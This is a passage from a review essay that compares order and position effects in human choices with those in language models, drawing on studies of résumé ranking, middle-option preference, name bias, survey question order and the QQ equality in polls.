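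The two reference points also differ in where they come from. In sensation weighting, the reference level depends partly on the current surroundings, so it can move during an experiment. Researchers could test whether a model's reference point moves too by putting several weak résumés in the prompt before the pair. The model should start to favour the first of two middling candidates if the prompt helps to set the reference point, but its preference should stay the same if training alone sets it.

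A reference point from training also fits poorly with GPT-4o-mini's results, since the model already favoured the second candidate when both résumés were Good. The reference point would have to be above a good applicant, which is odd for an average of the training data. A constant bias towards the second position would explain the result without such a high reference point. With the weights above and b = −0.3, the switch happens at a value of 1.5 instead of 0. Pairs of equal quality can't distinguish these explanations, because both only move the switching point.

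#### When the wording sets no direction

The human shift depends on the direction of comparison, that is, which option people judge (the subject) and which they use as the standard (the referent). In "I like the apple more than the pear", the apple is the subject of the comparison and the pear is the referent.

Theories of feature matching explain why this might matter. Suppose one flat has a balcony and a fireplace, and another has a garden and a garage. Someone who starts from the first flat looks for a balcony and a fireplace in the second, doesn't find them, and concludes that the first is better. If the flats differ only in their faults, such as damp in one and noise in the other, the same comparison makes the first seem worse.

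Englund and Hellström tested whether the shift came from the wording or from the positions on the page. In their first experiment, 168 psychology students in Stockholm compared 24 pairs of items printed side by side, as before. But instead of completing a sentence about the left item, they chose an arrow pointing to the item they preferred, so neither item was the subject of the answer.

The shift disappeared. The left and right items had equal weights of 0.76, and the order effect was unrelated to how much people liked the pair. Given the margin of error, the left item's weight could exceed the right's by at most about 0.015, so any such effect would have to be small.

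A second experiment used the original sentences again but printed one item above the other. Among these 174 students, the upper item had a weight of 0.72 and the lower item 0.65. The shift returned, so the sentences produced it in both layouts. Arrows and sentences may differ in more than comparison direction, but the result agrees with an earlier interview study by Michaela Wänke, who varied direction and word order separately and found that only direction mattered.

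The shift in people disappeared when the wording made neither option the subject, and this matters more for the claim about models than the original discovery does. Yin and colleagues used that kind of wording when they asked models for "the strongest candidate" or the best colour for a child's room, and the models still shifted.

The effect in people was also small. A difference of 0.07 in weight moves the average answer for two well-liked things by about a seventh of a step on a six-step scale. If people had been forced to choose, and their answers varied as much as in the arrow experiment, they would have chosen the first of two such things roughly 54% of the time. By comparison, GPT-4o-mini chose the first of two Ideal colours 98% of the time.

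#### The opposite pattern

People can also show the reverse shift. In 1967, S. D. Koh played pairs of musical excerpts matched for pleasantness, with six seconds between them. Listeners tended to prefer the second of two pleasant excerpts and the first of two unpleasant ones. Sensation weighting gives this result if the second option has the heavier weight.

*Time-Order Effects for Aesthetic Preference*, by Hellström, found that the second item in a pair carried more weight with other materials. In one experiment, 32 students compared colour patterns shown for a tenth of a second each, and in another, 30 people compared seven-note jingles. Hellström put the reference level below the average pattern and the average jingle, and attributed this to the drab surroundings, a grey screen for the patterns and the rumble of a computer fan for the jingles. The estimates are rough, but they show how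 different this reference level is from one fixed by training.

When 82 people later saw the same kind of colour patterns side by side, the order effect no longer depended significantly on how much they liked the patterns.

Li and Epley (2009), in *When the best appears to be saved for last*, attribute the reverse shift to fading memory. As people forget the details of an option, they judge it more like a typical member of its category, so a good painting seems less good and a bad one less bad. By the time people choose, they have forgotten the most about the first option, which makes them less likely to pick it among good options and more likely to pick it among bad ones. Li and Epley found this pattern in choices among paintings, clips of singing auditions, jellybeans and faces.

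Yin and colleagues write that classical explanations such as memory limits can't readily account for an order effect that changes direction with quality. But Li and Epley used memory limits to predict such a change in people. The change they predicted is the reverse of the one in models, so their explanation doesn't fit the models' results. Still, the human literature already included a change of direction with quality.

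| Task | Two or more good options | Two or more bad options |
|---|---|---|
| People, sentences about the first item (Englund and Hellström) | First | Second |
| People, arrows (Englund and Hellström) | No clear preference for a position | No clear preference for a position |
| People, musical excerpts (Koh) | Second | First |
| People, options met one at a time (Li and Epley) | Last | First |
| Models, neutral question (Yin and colleagues) | First | Second |

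The human results don't all follow one rule. The wine tasters described earlier tried their wines one at a time and still favoured the first. In Carney and Banaji's parole experiment, the first of two criminals also had an advantage. This counts against the shift, but the advantage appeared only in reaction times.

Wording doesn't reliably determine the direction of the effect either. Hellström describes an experiment where students compared two sports using statements such as "tennis is more exciting than soccer". Only 35% found tennis more exciting when it came first, compared with 77% when soccer came first. A sport therefore did worse as the subject of the statement, although students presumably liked both. The 42-point gap also shows that order effects in people can be very large.

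In the same study, 55% found their male teachers more empathic than their female teachers when the question named the men first, but 12% did when it named the women first, so being named first helped the teachers. Hellström suggests that students liked sports more than average and teachers less than average, which would fit giving more weight to the second item, but this assumption was made after seeing the results.

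When the question sets no comparison direction, models favour the first of two good options and the second of two poor ones in nearly every answer. None of these human studies found that combination, so this narrower finding remains new.

### The middle option

Earlier human research documents the centrality bias even more clearly. In 2000, Shaw and colleagues published *Centrality preferences in choices among similar options*. *Multialternative Decision by Sampling*, which proposes a general model of human choice, includes a "centrality effect" among the findings it aims to explain. It defines this effect as a tendency to choose the option in the horizontal or vertical centre when all options are equally valuable.

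*Reachability Does Not Explain the Middle Preference* (Rodway, Schepman and Thoma, 2016) reviews many examples of people preferring middle options. People favour the middle of three pens taped to a wall and the middle cubicles in a row of four toilets. In a three-by-three grid of products on a screen, people were 60% more likely to choose the central product than similar products elsewhere. They also favour the person in the middle of a photograph of job candidates, a choice close to the hiring task that Yin and colleagues gave their models.

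Valenzuela and Raghubir called people's preference for the middle option the centre-stage effect in 2009, and attributed it to a belief that shops and other people put the best or most popular things in the middle. Rodway, Schepman and Lambert added evidence in 2012 from people choosing among five pictures in a row. The claim that nobody had documented this preference in people is therefore wrong.

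#### Good options and bad ones

The conditions under which people favour the middle are less like those in the models. If people believe that the best things are in the middle, the belief should help them choose among good things but not among bad ones. Rodway and colleagues reanalysed an earlier experiment in which people saw three faces or three paintings at once:

| Options | Chose left | Chose middle | Chose right |
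|---|---|---|---|
| Three good ones | 26 | 44 | 27 |
| Three bad ones | 23 | 28 | 45 |

People favoured the middle option when all three were good and the rightmost when all three were bad. If the choices were independent, chance would produce a difference this large between the good and bad sets about one time in 60.

Kreplin, Thoma and Rodway (2014), in *Looking behaviour and preference for artworks*, found a similar limit. Their 50 participants chose among three paintings in a row and favoured the central one only when the paintings were identical and pleasant. An eye-tracker showed that participants looked more at the central and left paintings, but they did not choose them correspondingly more often, so looking alone doesn't explain the preference.

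In the models, the preference for the middle appeared mostly among weaker options, as when GPT-4o-mini compared résumés below the top tier. The bias itself isn't new, but people seem to show it more among better options. The comparison is loose, because a "Good" or even a "Mediocre" résumé may still describe someone worth hiring, while the bad paintings were plainly unpleasant.

#### A place in space and a place in text

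Most of the human evidence comes from objects or pictures that people can see all at once. The second of three résumés in a prompt is in the middle only by order, not by location in space, so the closest human equivalent may be reading a list.

People often choose items in the middle of a list less often than items at either end. Bar-Hillel (2019), in *Why Didn't I See It Earlier?*, reports that items at both ends of a menu had a small but persistent advantage, in a laboratory and in a real restaurant, for drinks, main courses and desserts. *Position biases in sequential location selection* adds that this advantage occurs mainly in vertical menus.

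People do prefer the middle of some other written lists. Attali and Bar-Hillel reported in 2003 that people guessing on multiple-choice tests tend to choose middle answers, and that question writers tend to put the right answer there. According to *Online Food Choices*, Reijnen and colleagues found in 2019 that diners preferred dishes in the middle of a menu only when they liked the restaurant's type of cuisine.

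Whether the human preference for the middle item could carry over to text also depends on its cause. Bar-Hillel explains the preference on shelves by the middle being easy to reach, which has no equivalent in a prompt. Rodway and colleagues reply that ease of reach can't explain why the preference disappears when the items are bad. If people instead choose the middle because they believe the best things are there, they could express that belief in writing, and a model could learn it.

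#### One explanation for two biases

Yin and colleagues could not see how to extend the reference-point explanation to the preference for the middle option. Sensation weighting models pairs, but its arithmetic also works for three options. Suppose the first, middle and last options have weights of 0.8, 0.5 and 0.6, and the reference level is again 0. If each option is worth 2, the weighted values are 1.6, 1.0 and 1.2, so the first option has the highest value. If each is worth −2, the weighted values are −1.6, −1.0 and −1.2, so the middle option has the highest value.

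GPT-4o-mini shows this pattern with résumés. Its preference for the middle could therefore be the same effect as its shift with quality, rather than a separate bias. The weights are also plausible, because people remember the middle of a list worst, and a model might also make less use of what it reads there.

The explanation fits Llama 3 8B less well. When choosing among three Fair colours, Llama split its choices between the first and last, so under this explanation the middle position would have the lowest weight. Llama should then have favoured the middle of three bad options, but it never did.

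### Names

The claim about names is harder to check because of the words "under comparable conditions". Claude 3 Haiku preferred Christopher Taylor to Andrew Harris in 82 of 128 direct comparisons (64%). Yin and colleagues also swapped the names while leaving the address and other personal details in place, to make sure the model was responding to the name. A strictly comparable human study would need recruiters to judge the same résumés under the same names.

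People do prefer some names to others. In studies published in 2012, Simon Laham, Peter Koval and Adam Alter found that participants judged easy-to-pronounce names, and the people who had them, more favourably than hard-to-pronounce ones.

Ease of pronunciation doesn't explain Claude's choices. Taylor, Harris and Clark are all short, common English surnames, yet Claude favoured people called Clark and avoided people called Harris. A comparable result in humans would have to show a preference among names that are about equally familiar and easy to pronounce.

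The newer models tested by Blumer and colleagues don't seem to favour names just because they are familiar. A name's overall frequency in the American population made almost no difference, and the models chose the more common name in 45% to 52% of comparisons. When the name was popular mattered more. The name more popular among babies born in 2020 won 65% to 75% of the time, while the one more popular in 1960 won only 34% to 42%.

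Those popularity figures reflect human taste, because parents chose the names. To that extent, the models' choices match those of recent parents and don't show a separate preference. But a recruiter who reads "Christopher Taylor" is choosing an employee, not naming a baby, and a name that suits a newborn may count against an applicant if it makes the applicant seem young.

The claim that the name bias is novel remains unproven. Human preferences for names are well documented, but the studies described here don't show whether people prefer one ordinary name to another when choosing between equally good applicants.

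### A test that varies the comparison direction

The shift with quality is the claim that a single experiment could do most to settle. Researchers would show people and models the same pairs of good and weak résumés, in both orders, and vary which candidate the question treats as the subject. If Ana's résumé comes first and Ben's second, the two explanations predict these choices:

| Question | If the shift follows the comparison direction | If the shift follows the place in the list |
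|---|---|---|
| Is Ana stronger or weaker than Ben? | Ana if both are good, Ben if both are weak | Ana if both are good, Ben if both are weak |
| Is Ben stronger or weaker than Ana? | Ben if both are good, Ana if both are weak | Ana if both are good, Ben if both are weak |
| Who is stronger? | No shift | Ana if both are good, Ben if both are weak |

Models' choices have already shifted with order under the neutral question. That could mean they respond to position alone, or that they treat the first candidate as the subject unless the question makes the other candidate the subject. Asking whether Ben is stronger or weaker than Ana would distinguish these possibilities. If the shift reverses, models depend on comparison direction much as people do, but start with a default that the students in Stockholm did not show.

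The order in which the question names the candidates could also have an effect. "Compared with Ana, is Ben stronger or weaker?" keeps Ben as the subject but names Ana first, so the researchers should include both this form and "Is Ben stronger or weaker than Ana?" They should also alternate "stronger or weaker" with "weaker or stronger".

Changing the question doesn't guarantee that participants compare the candidates in the intended direction. Englund and Hellström warn that researchers can argue in a circle if they assume that whichever option fits their theory was the subject of the comparison. They recommend estimating the weight given to each option instead. Each participant, human or model, would rate every résumé separately, and the researchers would then calculate how strongly the ratings of the first and second résumés predict the choice. This requires pairs of unequal quality as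 well as equal ones.

The human part needs many participants because people's choices may shift by only a few percentage points. Suppose people choose the first candidate 55% of the time when both are good and 45% when both are weak. If each person makes one choice, researchers would need about 390 people for each kind of pair under each wording to have an 80% chance of detecting that difference. The three questions in the table would therefore require about 2,300 people.

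## Giving people and models the same task

Researchers need an experiment in which people and models do the same task in the same orders, because earlier research can't show how people would respond to a task that nobody has given them. Usually, though, they test only the models. They give them an experiment that psychologists ran on people years ago and compare the new answers with the old ones. For order effects, the human data has mostly come from work published between 1946 and 2019, so the people and the models were not tested together.

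### Building the match

Vitali and Banaji's study is one of the closest matches so far between a task given to people and one given to models. In 2019, Cao, Kleiman-Weiner and Banaji told people that a man and a woman had both performed surgery, and that someone called Person X thought the man was more likely to be a doctor. People then rated how fair, just, accurate and intelligent Person X's statement was. Vitali and Banaji gave the same scenarios and seven-point scales to GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet. As in the original, half of the sessions introduced the man first and the other half introduced the woman first.

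The history of earlier answers has to match for people and models, as well as the wording. People remember what they have just answered, so Vitali and Banaji ran each session as one conversation and kept the model's earlier answers in its input. They also started each new session with no earlier answers, just as a new participant would start.

But the same earlier material can affect people and models differently. In one experiment, Cao and colleagues put unrelated questions between the two main parts to keep them separate, such as how many American households have pets. The models answered the same filler questions. Time and distraction blur people's memory of the first part, but its exact text remains in a model's input.

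The response format usually has to change a little. People had sliders and text boxes, while the models received a template to fill in. Some researchers read the probabilities of the model's first token instead of having it write an answer. *Probable but Not Valid* (2026), a study of models as stand-ins for survey respondents, notes that these probabilities often disagree with the answer the model writes. A researcher who uses them may therefore be comparing people's answers with something other than the model's answer.

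An exact copy of a human experiment is sometimes a mistake, because the model may have read about the original. In the Music Lab experiment of 2006, Salganik, Dodds and Watts had people choose among 48 songs by unknown bands. Hashemi and colleagues repeated it with models in *LLM Multi-Agent Systems Are Vulnerable to Herding and Runaway Cascades*, but used 48 new songs because a model could have learned from its training text which of the original songs became popular. The drawback is that no person has ever chosen among the new songs.

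Exposure to a published experiment during training can more easily explain why a model responds like people than why it responds differently. This is a serious worry for an experiment as famous as Asch's lists of traits, but a smaller one when models do something that the participants in the published study did not.

### One model is not a crowd

When researchers ask a model the same question 210 times, the answers are all draws from one probability distribution, as Hashemi and colleagues point out. Repeating the question measures that distribution more precisely, but it doesn't add participants with different backgrounds or opinions. Answers from 210 people vary partly because each person wavers and partly because people disagree with one another.

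The spread of answers affects the measured size of an order effect, because many measures divide the shift by that spread. In the surgery scenario, people's average ratings of Person X had a standard deviation of 1.41 points, compared with 0.33 for GPT-4o. If a change of order moved both by 0.2 points, the effect would be 0.14 standard deviations in people and 0.6 in GPT-4o. By the usual conventions, the human effect would fall below the threshold for a small effect, while the model's would count as medium. Claude's ratings had a standard deviation of only 0.02, so almost any shift would produce a very large effect size.

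Giving each call a different persona only partly helps. Hashemi and colleagues told every agent its age, gender, country and two favourite kinds of music, in proportions that roughly matched the Music Lab participants, but they don't claim that any agent stands for a real listener. In *Beyond Marginal Distributions*, Williams, Weeber and colleagues (2026) tested personas against answers to the World Values Survey, an international survey of beliefs and values. They prompted the small model Phi-3 to answer as a member of one of ten groups, such as Germans or conservatives, and also tested a version trained on text from each group. Neither method reproduced the correlations between people's answers to different questions.

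It is safer to report a shift in the units of the original scale and to count models, not calls, as the sample when drawing conclusions about models in general. Vitali and Banaji's sample is then two models.

### Found in models but not in people

The clearest order effect that people don't share comes from a version of the Person X task with three other jobs. A man and a woman had both carved up a pig, extinguished a fire or poured concrete, and Person X thought the man was more likely to be a butcher, firefighter or construction worker. Cao and colleagues had ratings from 604 people, and Vitali and Banaji collected 630 ratings from each model.

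They report the effect of order as η² (eta squared), which here means

η² = variation due to the effect ÷ (variation due to the effect + unexplained variation)

The interaction in the table measures how much the effect of order depended on the job. The last row gives the published figures converted to points on the seven-point scale.

| | People | GPT-4o | Claude 3.7 Sonnet |
|---|---|---|---|
| η² for order | 0.002 | 0.269 | 0.116 |
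| η² for the interaction of order and job | 0.002 | 0.377 | 0.285 |
| Average shift with order | 0.2 points | 0.6 points | 0.3 points |

The contrast is much smaller when measured in points, because the models' ratings varied so little. The human shift has a margin of error of about 0.3 points, so GPT-4o's average shift is reliably larger than people's, but Claude's is not.

The evidence for an interaction between order and job is stronger. Judging from the figures, most of each model's shift came from a single job. GPT-4o's ratings moved by at least 1.3 points for the construction worker, and Claude's moved by about one point for the firefighter. In the human sample, no job produced a shift of more than about 0.4 points.

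Before rating Person X, each participant had to say whether the man was less likely, equally likely or more likely than the woman to hold the job. GPT-4o answered "equally likely" nearly every time for the butcher and the firefighter, but only 56% of the time for the construction worker. Claude gave that answer nearly every time for the butcher and the construction worker, but only 39% of the time for the firefighter. Each model's ratings therefore depended most on order for the job where its first answer varied most. The order may have changed the first answer, which may then have affected the rating. Comparing the first answers in the two orders would test this.

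People were also divided, with between 36% and 42% siding with Person X on each job, but order had no detectable effect on their ratings. An evenly split group can consist entirely of people with firm, opposing views that a change of order won't affect. A single model that splits its answers to one question has no firm preference, and order effects in models tend to be largest in that case.

The experiment may also have varied more than order. In the surgery scenario of their main study, Vitali and Banaji changed both the order and the direction of the comparison, which can reverse people's preferences. When the man came first, Person X said that the man was *more* likely to be a doctor than the woman. When the woman came first, Person X said that she was *less* likely to be one than the man. If the experiment with the three jobs did the same, the models may have been responding to who was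 the subject of the sentence, not to who came first. They would still differ from people, who also received both versions.

When Vitali and Banaji first ran the surgery scenario, order made no significant difference to the ratings given by people, GPT-4o or Claude. Claude's result is uninformative because 99.5% of its responses gave Person X the lowest possible rating on all four scales, so those ratings could not have fallen further. GPT-4o's ratings had room to change in response to order, but did not change significantly.

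### Shared, but larger in models

In the hospital task described earlier, first asking how many doctors and nurses perform surgery changed people's estimates of whether the man was the doctor or the nurse, and changed the models' estimates more.

Much of the gap may come from what the models believe about nurses. Suppose the man performed the surgery. Let π be the chance that he is the doctor before that news, a the share of male doctors who perform surgery, and b the share of male nurses who do. Bayes' rule then gives

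chance that he is the doctor = πa ÷ (πa + (1 − π)b)

With π = 67%, a = 50% and b = 5%, the answer is 95%. If b is zero, the answer is 100% whatever the other numbers are. In at least 99% of sessions, the models said that exactly 0% of nurses perform surgery, while people tended to allow that some nurses do.

This probably explains why Claude always answered 100% when the questions about surgery came first. It had already written that no nurse performs surgery, so 100% was the only consistent answer. When those questions came last, it typically answered 95%, which contradicted the belief it then stated. "Bias" is an odd name for the effect of the early questions, because they made Claude's answers more coherent. People who thought that a few nurses perform surgery were not committed to one particular answer by that belief. A model with human-like beliefs about nurses might have shown a much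 smaller effect.

Vitali and Banaji repeated the task with a pilot and a flight attendant, one of whom had talked to air traffic control. As before, asking first how many pilots and flight attendants do this changed the models' estimates, but it had no detectable effect on the 348 people. The same change of order had affected people in the earlier story, so a researcher who had run only the airline version could easily have concluded that the bias was unique to models.

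### Stronger in people

The song experiment gave the opposite result. In the relevant condition, each agent received a list of 48 song titles in random order, with no information about others' choices, and picked four whose lyrics it would read. Each of 13 models did this 1,440 times. Without position bias, each place on the list would receive about 120 picks per model, and chance would rarely shift that count by more than about 20.

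Most models picked almost evenly across positions in the list, while people strongly favoured the top. Gemma 3 4B and GPT-4o mini were partial exceptions, with a modest preference for early positions. The human figures come from people in the original experiment who saw a randomly ordered single-column list.

Hashemi and colleagues suggest that people lack the mental resources to consider 48 titles, so they don't explore the whole list. If so, the human bias reflects where people stop looking more than what they prefer. A model's input contains the entire list, and the model doesn't tire before the end. A fairer test, in Firestone's sense, would have people read every title before choosing, which might reduce their bias toward the top a good deal.

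The two experiments also differed in other ways. People listened to the songs, chose how many to try, and could download them. The models read lyrics, had to pick exactly four songs, and then said whether they would recommend each one. People tried a similar number, between 3.6 and 3.8 on average, but they could try one song before deciding whether to look further down the list, while a model named all four at once. Hashemi and colleagues treat the human data as a rough benchmark and say that researchers need to run the new version on people.

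Models don't always treat long lists this evenly. Lin and colleagues found that when models chose from up to 160 options, one of which was correct, their answers clustered near the front of the list. The agents in the song experiment had favourite genres, which may have given them reasons to prefer some titles regardless of position.

A difference in position bias between people and models can also distort comparisons of other behaviour. The song experiment was designed mainly to measure herding, the tendency to choose whatever is already popular. In one condition, the most popular songs were at the top of the list, so people who simply click near the top would seem to follow the crowd. Hashemi and colleagues think this made people look more prone to herding than they are, and they propose a check that puts the least popular songs first. This would separate the two tendencies, because people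 who follow the crowd would have to choose songs further down the list.

### Famous experiments with mixed results

#### Lists of traits

Asch found that early traits count for more when people form an impression of someone. Hämäläinen (2025), in *On Psychology of AI*, built 200 pairs of job candidates from Asch's adjectives. Both candidates in a pair had the same three good traits and three bad ones, but one list began with the good traits and the other with the bad.

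When the models were given both candidates and had to choose one to interview, GPT-4o picked the candidate whose good traits came first 65.5% of the time and the other 31% of the time. Gemini 1.5 Flash picked each candidate 47.5% of the time. Claude 3.5 Sonnet refused every time, on the grounds that the two candidates had the same characteristics.

The result changed when the models rated each candidate separately from 1 to 5:

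| | GPT-4o | Gemini 1.5 Flash | Claude 3.5 Sonnet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Higher rating when good traits came first | 9.5% | 1.5% | 5% |
| Higher rating when bad traits came first | 23% | 59% | 17.5% |
| Same rating | 67.5% | 39.5% | 77.5% |

All three models now favoured the candidate whose good traits came last, each by a margin too large to be chance. Changing the response format was enough to reverse GPT-4o's preference. The many equal ratings don't prove that order usually has no effect, because a small change in a model's assessment won't always change a whole-number rating.

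Hämäläinen describes Asch's participants as comparing two candidates, but each of Asch's groups heard only one description. The separate ratings are therefore closer to Asch's experiment, and they go against his finding. The match is still loose, because Asch's participants listened to the words, described the person in detail, and were not hiring anyone.

#### Similar countries

In the 1970s, Amos Tversky and Itamar Gati asked two groups of people to rate the similarity of 21 pairs of countries from 0 to 20. The groups received the countries within each pair in opposite orders. Ratings were higher when the less prominent country came first, so North Korea seemed more similar to China than China did to North Korea. Tversky and Gati proposed that people use the more prominent country as the standard. Someone who starts from China thinks of its size and economy, which North Korea doesn't share.

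In *Investigating Context Effects in Similarity Judgements in Large Language Models*, Uprety, Liu and colleagues (2024) gave the same pairs to eight models, including GPT-4 and several versions of Llama. They tested each model at four temperatures and with three wordings, for a total of 96 combinations. A combination counted as human-like if it showed the human asymmetry when the model saw one order at a time, and no significant asymmetry when one prompt contained both orders. They report nine such combinations but list only eight.

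Even nine is weak evidence, because about five of the 96 combinations would pass the first condition by chance at the 5% level they used. The lowest of the eight p-values listed is .017, and the lowest of 96 would often be smaller than that even if there were no effect. GPT-4 passed at a temperature of 0.5 with the wording closest to the original, and Uprety and colleagues conclude that it is aligned with human judgments in this setting. It did not pass at the other three temperatures, so chance explains the pass at least as well.

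The three wordings could have helped test whether the asymmetry depends on the direction of comparison. "How similar is A to B?" makes A the subject, while "How similar are A and B?" leaves the direction open and should weaken the asymmetry if Tversky and Gati were right. Three of the eight successes came from the open wording, about what an even spread over the three wordings would give, but eight successes are too few to conclude much either way.

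#### The order of premises

Models and people agree better on logic puzzles. Consider these premises:

- She is quiet and clever, or tall and athletic.
- She is quiet.

Many people wrongly conclude that she is clever, although she could be tall, athletic and quiet without being clever. On one theory of reasoning, people treat the "or" sentence as a question with two possible answers. When they learn that she is quiet, which fits one answer, they drop the other too early. If they learn that she is quiet before they read the "or" sentence, they don't yet have an answer to drop.

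Richardson, Kearns and colleagues (2025), in *Theory-Grounded Evaluation of Human-Like Fallacy Patterns in LLM Reasoning*, used this theory to generate 383 puzzles that should lead people into a fallacy. They gave the puzzles to 38 models and set them in invented scenarios, such as an alchemist's laboratory, so that the models could not have seen them before. Reversing the order of the premises turned between 20% and 88% of a model's fallacies into correct answers, depending on the model. The change was significant for 27 of the 38 models.

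The significance tests imply that o1-mini's 50% was one fallacy out of two, while GPT-4.5's 68% was 17 out of 25. The direction of the change is partly due to the researchers choosing puzzles that the theory predicts people will get wrong in the original order. Some fallacies would also disappear if the model answered the same prompt again, so the effect of order alone is probably smaller than these percentages.

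The human evidence comes from a 1997 study by Girotto and colleagues, who used different problems from those given to the models. The study shows that reordering premises can improve people's reasoning, as it did with the circle and the triangle described earlier. Because the problems differed, nobody can tell from these data whether the effect is larger in models.

#### Ordering stock

A shopkeeper has to order goods before knowing how many customers will come, and unsold goods are worthless. If each unit costs c and sells for p, the best order is the quantity that demand will stay below with probability (p − c) ÷ p. Suppose the price is 12 and demand is equally likely to be any number from 1 to 300. The best order is then about 225 if each unit costs 3, and about 75 if each costs 9. People tend to order too close to the average demand of 150.

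Liu, Chen and Zhong (2025), in *Large Language Newsvendor*, had three models play this game for 15 rounds and compared them with people from an experiment published in 2000. Some runs began with the low cost, which gives a high profit margin, and others with the high cost. Their published scores imply these average orders when the margin was low and the best order was about 75:

| | Low margin came first | Low margin came second |
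|---|---|---|
| People | 170 | 134 |
| GPT-4 | 172 | 179 |
| GPT-4o | 158 | 179 |
| LLaMA-8B | 160 | 157 |

People did better when they played the low-margin game second, perhaps because they had already practiced. GPT-4o did worse when it played that game second, possibly because the large orders from the earlier game carried over. In the high-margin game, the sequence changed the average order by less than ten units for people and for every model.

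Liu and colleagues conclude that models show an order effect analogous to the human one, but their table suggests an opposite effect for GPT-4o and very little effect for the other two models. Their main evidence is that the models kept their habits when the margin changed. GPT-4, for example, moved its order quantity towards the latest demand in 77.5% of early rounds, when the margin was high, and in 80% of rounds after it switched to low. But a model that always adjusts towards the latest demand would do that whichever margin came first.

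The human figures are also in doubt. Liu and colleagues report that people ordered an average of 134 with the low margin overall, and also 134 when they faced it second. These averages can't both be right if people who faced it first averaged 170. The study had only ten repetitions per condition and reports no significance test for this effect.

### Survey questions

Survey studies seem to contradict each other on whether models share human response biases. Tjuatja and colleagues found in 2024 that models do not show human-like biases. According to the summary in *Probable but Not Valid*, the models lacked even acquiescence, the tendency to agree with whatever a question proposes, and they reacted to wording changes that don't affect people's answers. In 2025, Rupprecht and colleagues varied the wording and order of survey questions and found mostly a recency bias. *On the Credibility of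 Evaluating LLMs using Survey Questions* (2026) describes 2025 work on the World Values Survey as showing sensitivities that "mirror human response biases".

The two positions conflict less than they appear to, because they rest on different standards for calling a model human-like. One standard is whether the model has biases that people also have, such as recency bias. The other is whether its answers shift in the same direction as people's do on the same question. A model can meet the first standard without meeting the second.

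People usually show a recency bias when they hear the answers, not when they read them. A model's recency bias therefore resembles that of people answering by telephone and is the reverse of the bias readers show. Readers seem the natural comparison because a model receives text, but *GYROval* (2026), a test of cultural values in models, warns that the distinction between seeing and hearing does not carry over directly to models. It also describes the direction of models' order bias as disputed and its size as well established.

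Later results still conflict, though several suggest that models favour later answers. Williams and colleagues found that reversing the answer scale moved their models' average answers towards the options that now came later. *QSTN* (2025), a program for giving questionnaires to models, can reverse the answers, reorder the questions and change the labels, because earlier studies had found both recency bias and a preference for the letter A. A study that reverses the answers without separating them from their labels could confuse these two biases.

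According to *Probable but Not Valid*, earlier research found that models' survey answers move towards an even spread over the options once researchers adjust for order and labels. Order and labels may therefore have produced much of what looked like an opinion. Such an order effect is hard to compare with one in people who hold a view before they see the question.

Tjuatja and colleagues also tested trivial changes that people ignore, and this control would improve most of these comparisons. If a model's answers shift as much after a trivial change as after a change in order, the shift shows that the model is unstable in general, not that it has a particular bias about order.

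### The comparisons side by side

A close match in the table means that people and models received nearly the same items, orders and response scale.

| Task | People | Models | Quality of the match |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rating Person X, three jobs (Vitali and Banaji) | No detectable effect | Shift of a point or more for one job in each of two models | Close, but the comparison direction may have changed with the order |
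| Rating Person X, surgery (Vitali and Banaji, first test) | No detectable effect | No detectable effect | Close, but Claude nearly always gave the lowest rating |
| Estimating who is the doctor (Vitali and Banaji) | Effect size .33 | .54 and .74 | Close, but the models ruled out surgery by nurses |
| Estimating who is the pilot (Vitali and Banaji) | No detectable effect | Estimates shift | Close |
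| Picking songs from a list of 48 (Hashemi and colleagues) | Strong preference for the top | Nearly even in most of 13 models | Loose: different songs, interface and rules |
| Judging a list of traits (Hämäläinen) | Early traits count for more | Varies by model and format; good traits do better last in separate ratings | Loose: hiring decision, no new human data |
| Similarity of countries (Uprety and colleagues) | Higher when the less prominent country comes first | Same pattern in 8 or 9 of 96 combinations, not clearly more than chance | Fairly close, but the original is famous |
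| Logic puzzles (Richardson and colleagues) | Reordering premises can prevent errors | Same direction, significant in 27 of 38 models | Loose: different puzzles |
| Ordering stock (Liu and colleagues) | Better orders when the low margin comes second | Reverse in GPT-4o, little effect in two others | Fairly close task, but doubtful human figures and few runs |
| Survey answers (Rupprecht and colleagues; Williams and colleagues) | Early answers when reading, late ones when listening | Mostly late answers | Depends on whether the human group read or heard the options |

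## Testing a regularity in human answers: the QQ equality

A model can match the direction of a human order effect by luck, because there are only two directions. Matching the size is harder, but the size varies so much between human tasks that researchers need human data on the same task for comparison. A numerical rule that holds for people's answers across many topics would be a stricter test. A model would rarely satisfy it repeatedly by luck, and researchers could apply it to questions that nobody has yet asked people.

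The best-known candidate concerns pairs of questions in opinion polls, where an earlier question can change the answers to a later one. *Evolutionary Processes in Quantum Decision Theory*, for example, describes a poll from December 2008 in which 78% of people said they were dissatisfied with the way things were going in the country. The figure was 88% when the question came right after one about President George W. Bush.

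### What stayed fixed in the Clinton and Gore poll

In September 1997, Gallup asked 1,002 people whether Bill Clinton was honest and trustworthy, and asked the same about his vice-president, Al Gore. Half of them got the Clinton question first, and the other half got the Gore question first. Clinton's rating was 50% when his question came first and 57% when it came second, while Gore's fell from 68% to 60%. The gap between the two men was 18 points when comparing the ratings each received when asked about first, and 3 points when comparing those each received when asked about second.

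In *A Quantum Question Order Model Supported by Empirical Tests*, Wang and Busemeyer (2013) examined how people combined their two answers. They left out anyone who did not answer yes or no.

| Who is honest? | Clinton question first | Gore question first |
|---|---|---|
| Both | 49.0% | 56.3% |
| Only Clinton | 4.5% | 2.6% |
| Only Gore | 17.7% | 19.9% |
| Neither | 28.9% | 21.3% |
| **Different answers for the two men** | **22.1%** | **22.5%** |

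The order of the questions changed the share of people who trusted both men by seven points, but the share who trusted only one was nearly the same in both orders (0.221 and 0.225). With about 440 people in each group, chance would typically produce a gap of two or three points, so such a close match was partly luck.

### The equality

The QQ equality ("QQ" stands for "quantum question") states that the share of people who answer two yes-or-no questions differently is the same whichever question comes first. For questions A and B:

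p(A yes, then B no) + p(A no, then B yes) = p(B yes, then A no) + p(B no, then A yes)

The left side comes from people who got A first and the right side from people who got B first. The difference between the two sides is called q, so the equality holds when q is 0. Arithmetic doesn't force this, because the two sides describe different people. The equality also allows large order effects of several kinds, as four Gallup polls show:

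| Questions | "Yes" to the first-named, asked first → second | "Yes" to the second-named, asked first → second | Different answers in the two orders |
|---|---|---|---|
| Are Clinton and Gore honest? | 53% → 59% | 76% → 67% | 22.1% and 22.5% |
| Are Newt Gingrich and Bob Dole honest? | 48% → 41% | 69% → 71% | 40.3% and 40.6% |
| Do many white people dislike black people, and the reverse? | 42% → 54% | 46% → 56% | 17.9% and 19.8% |
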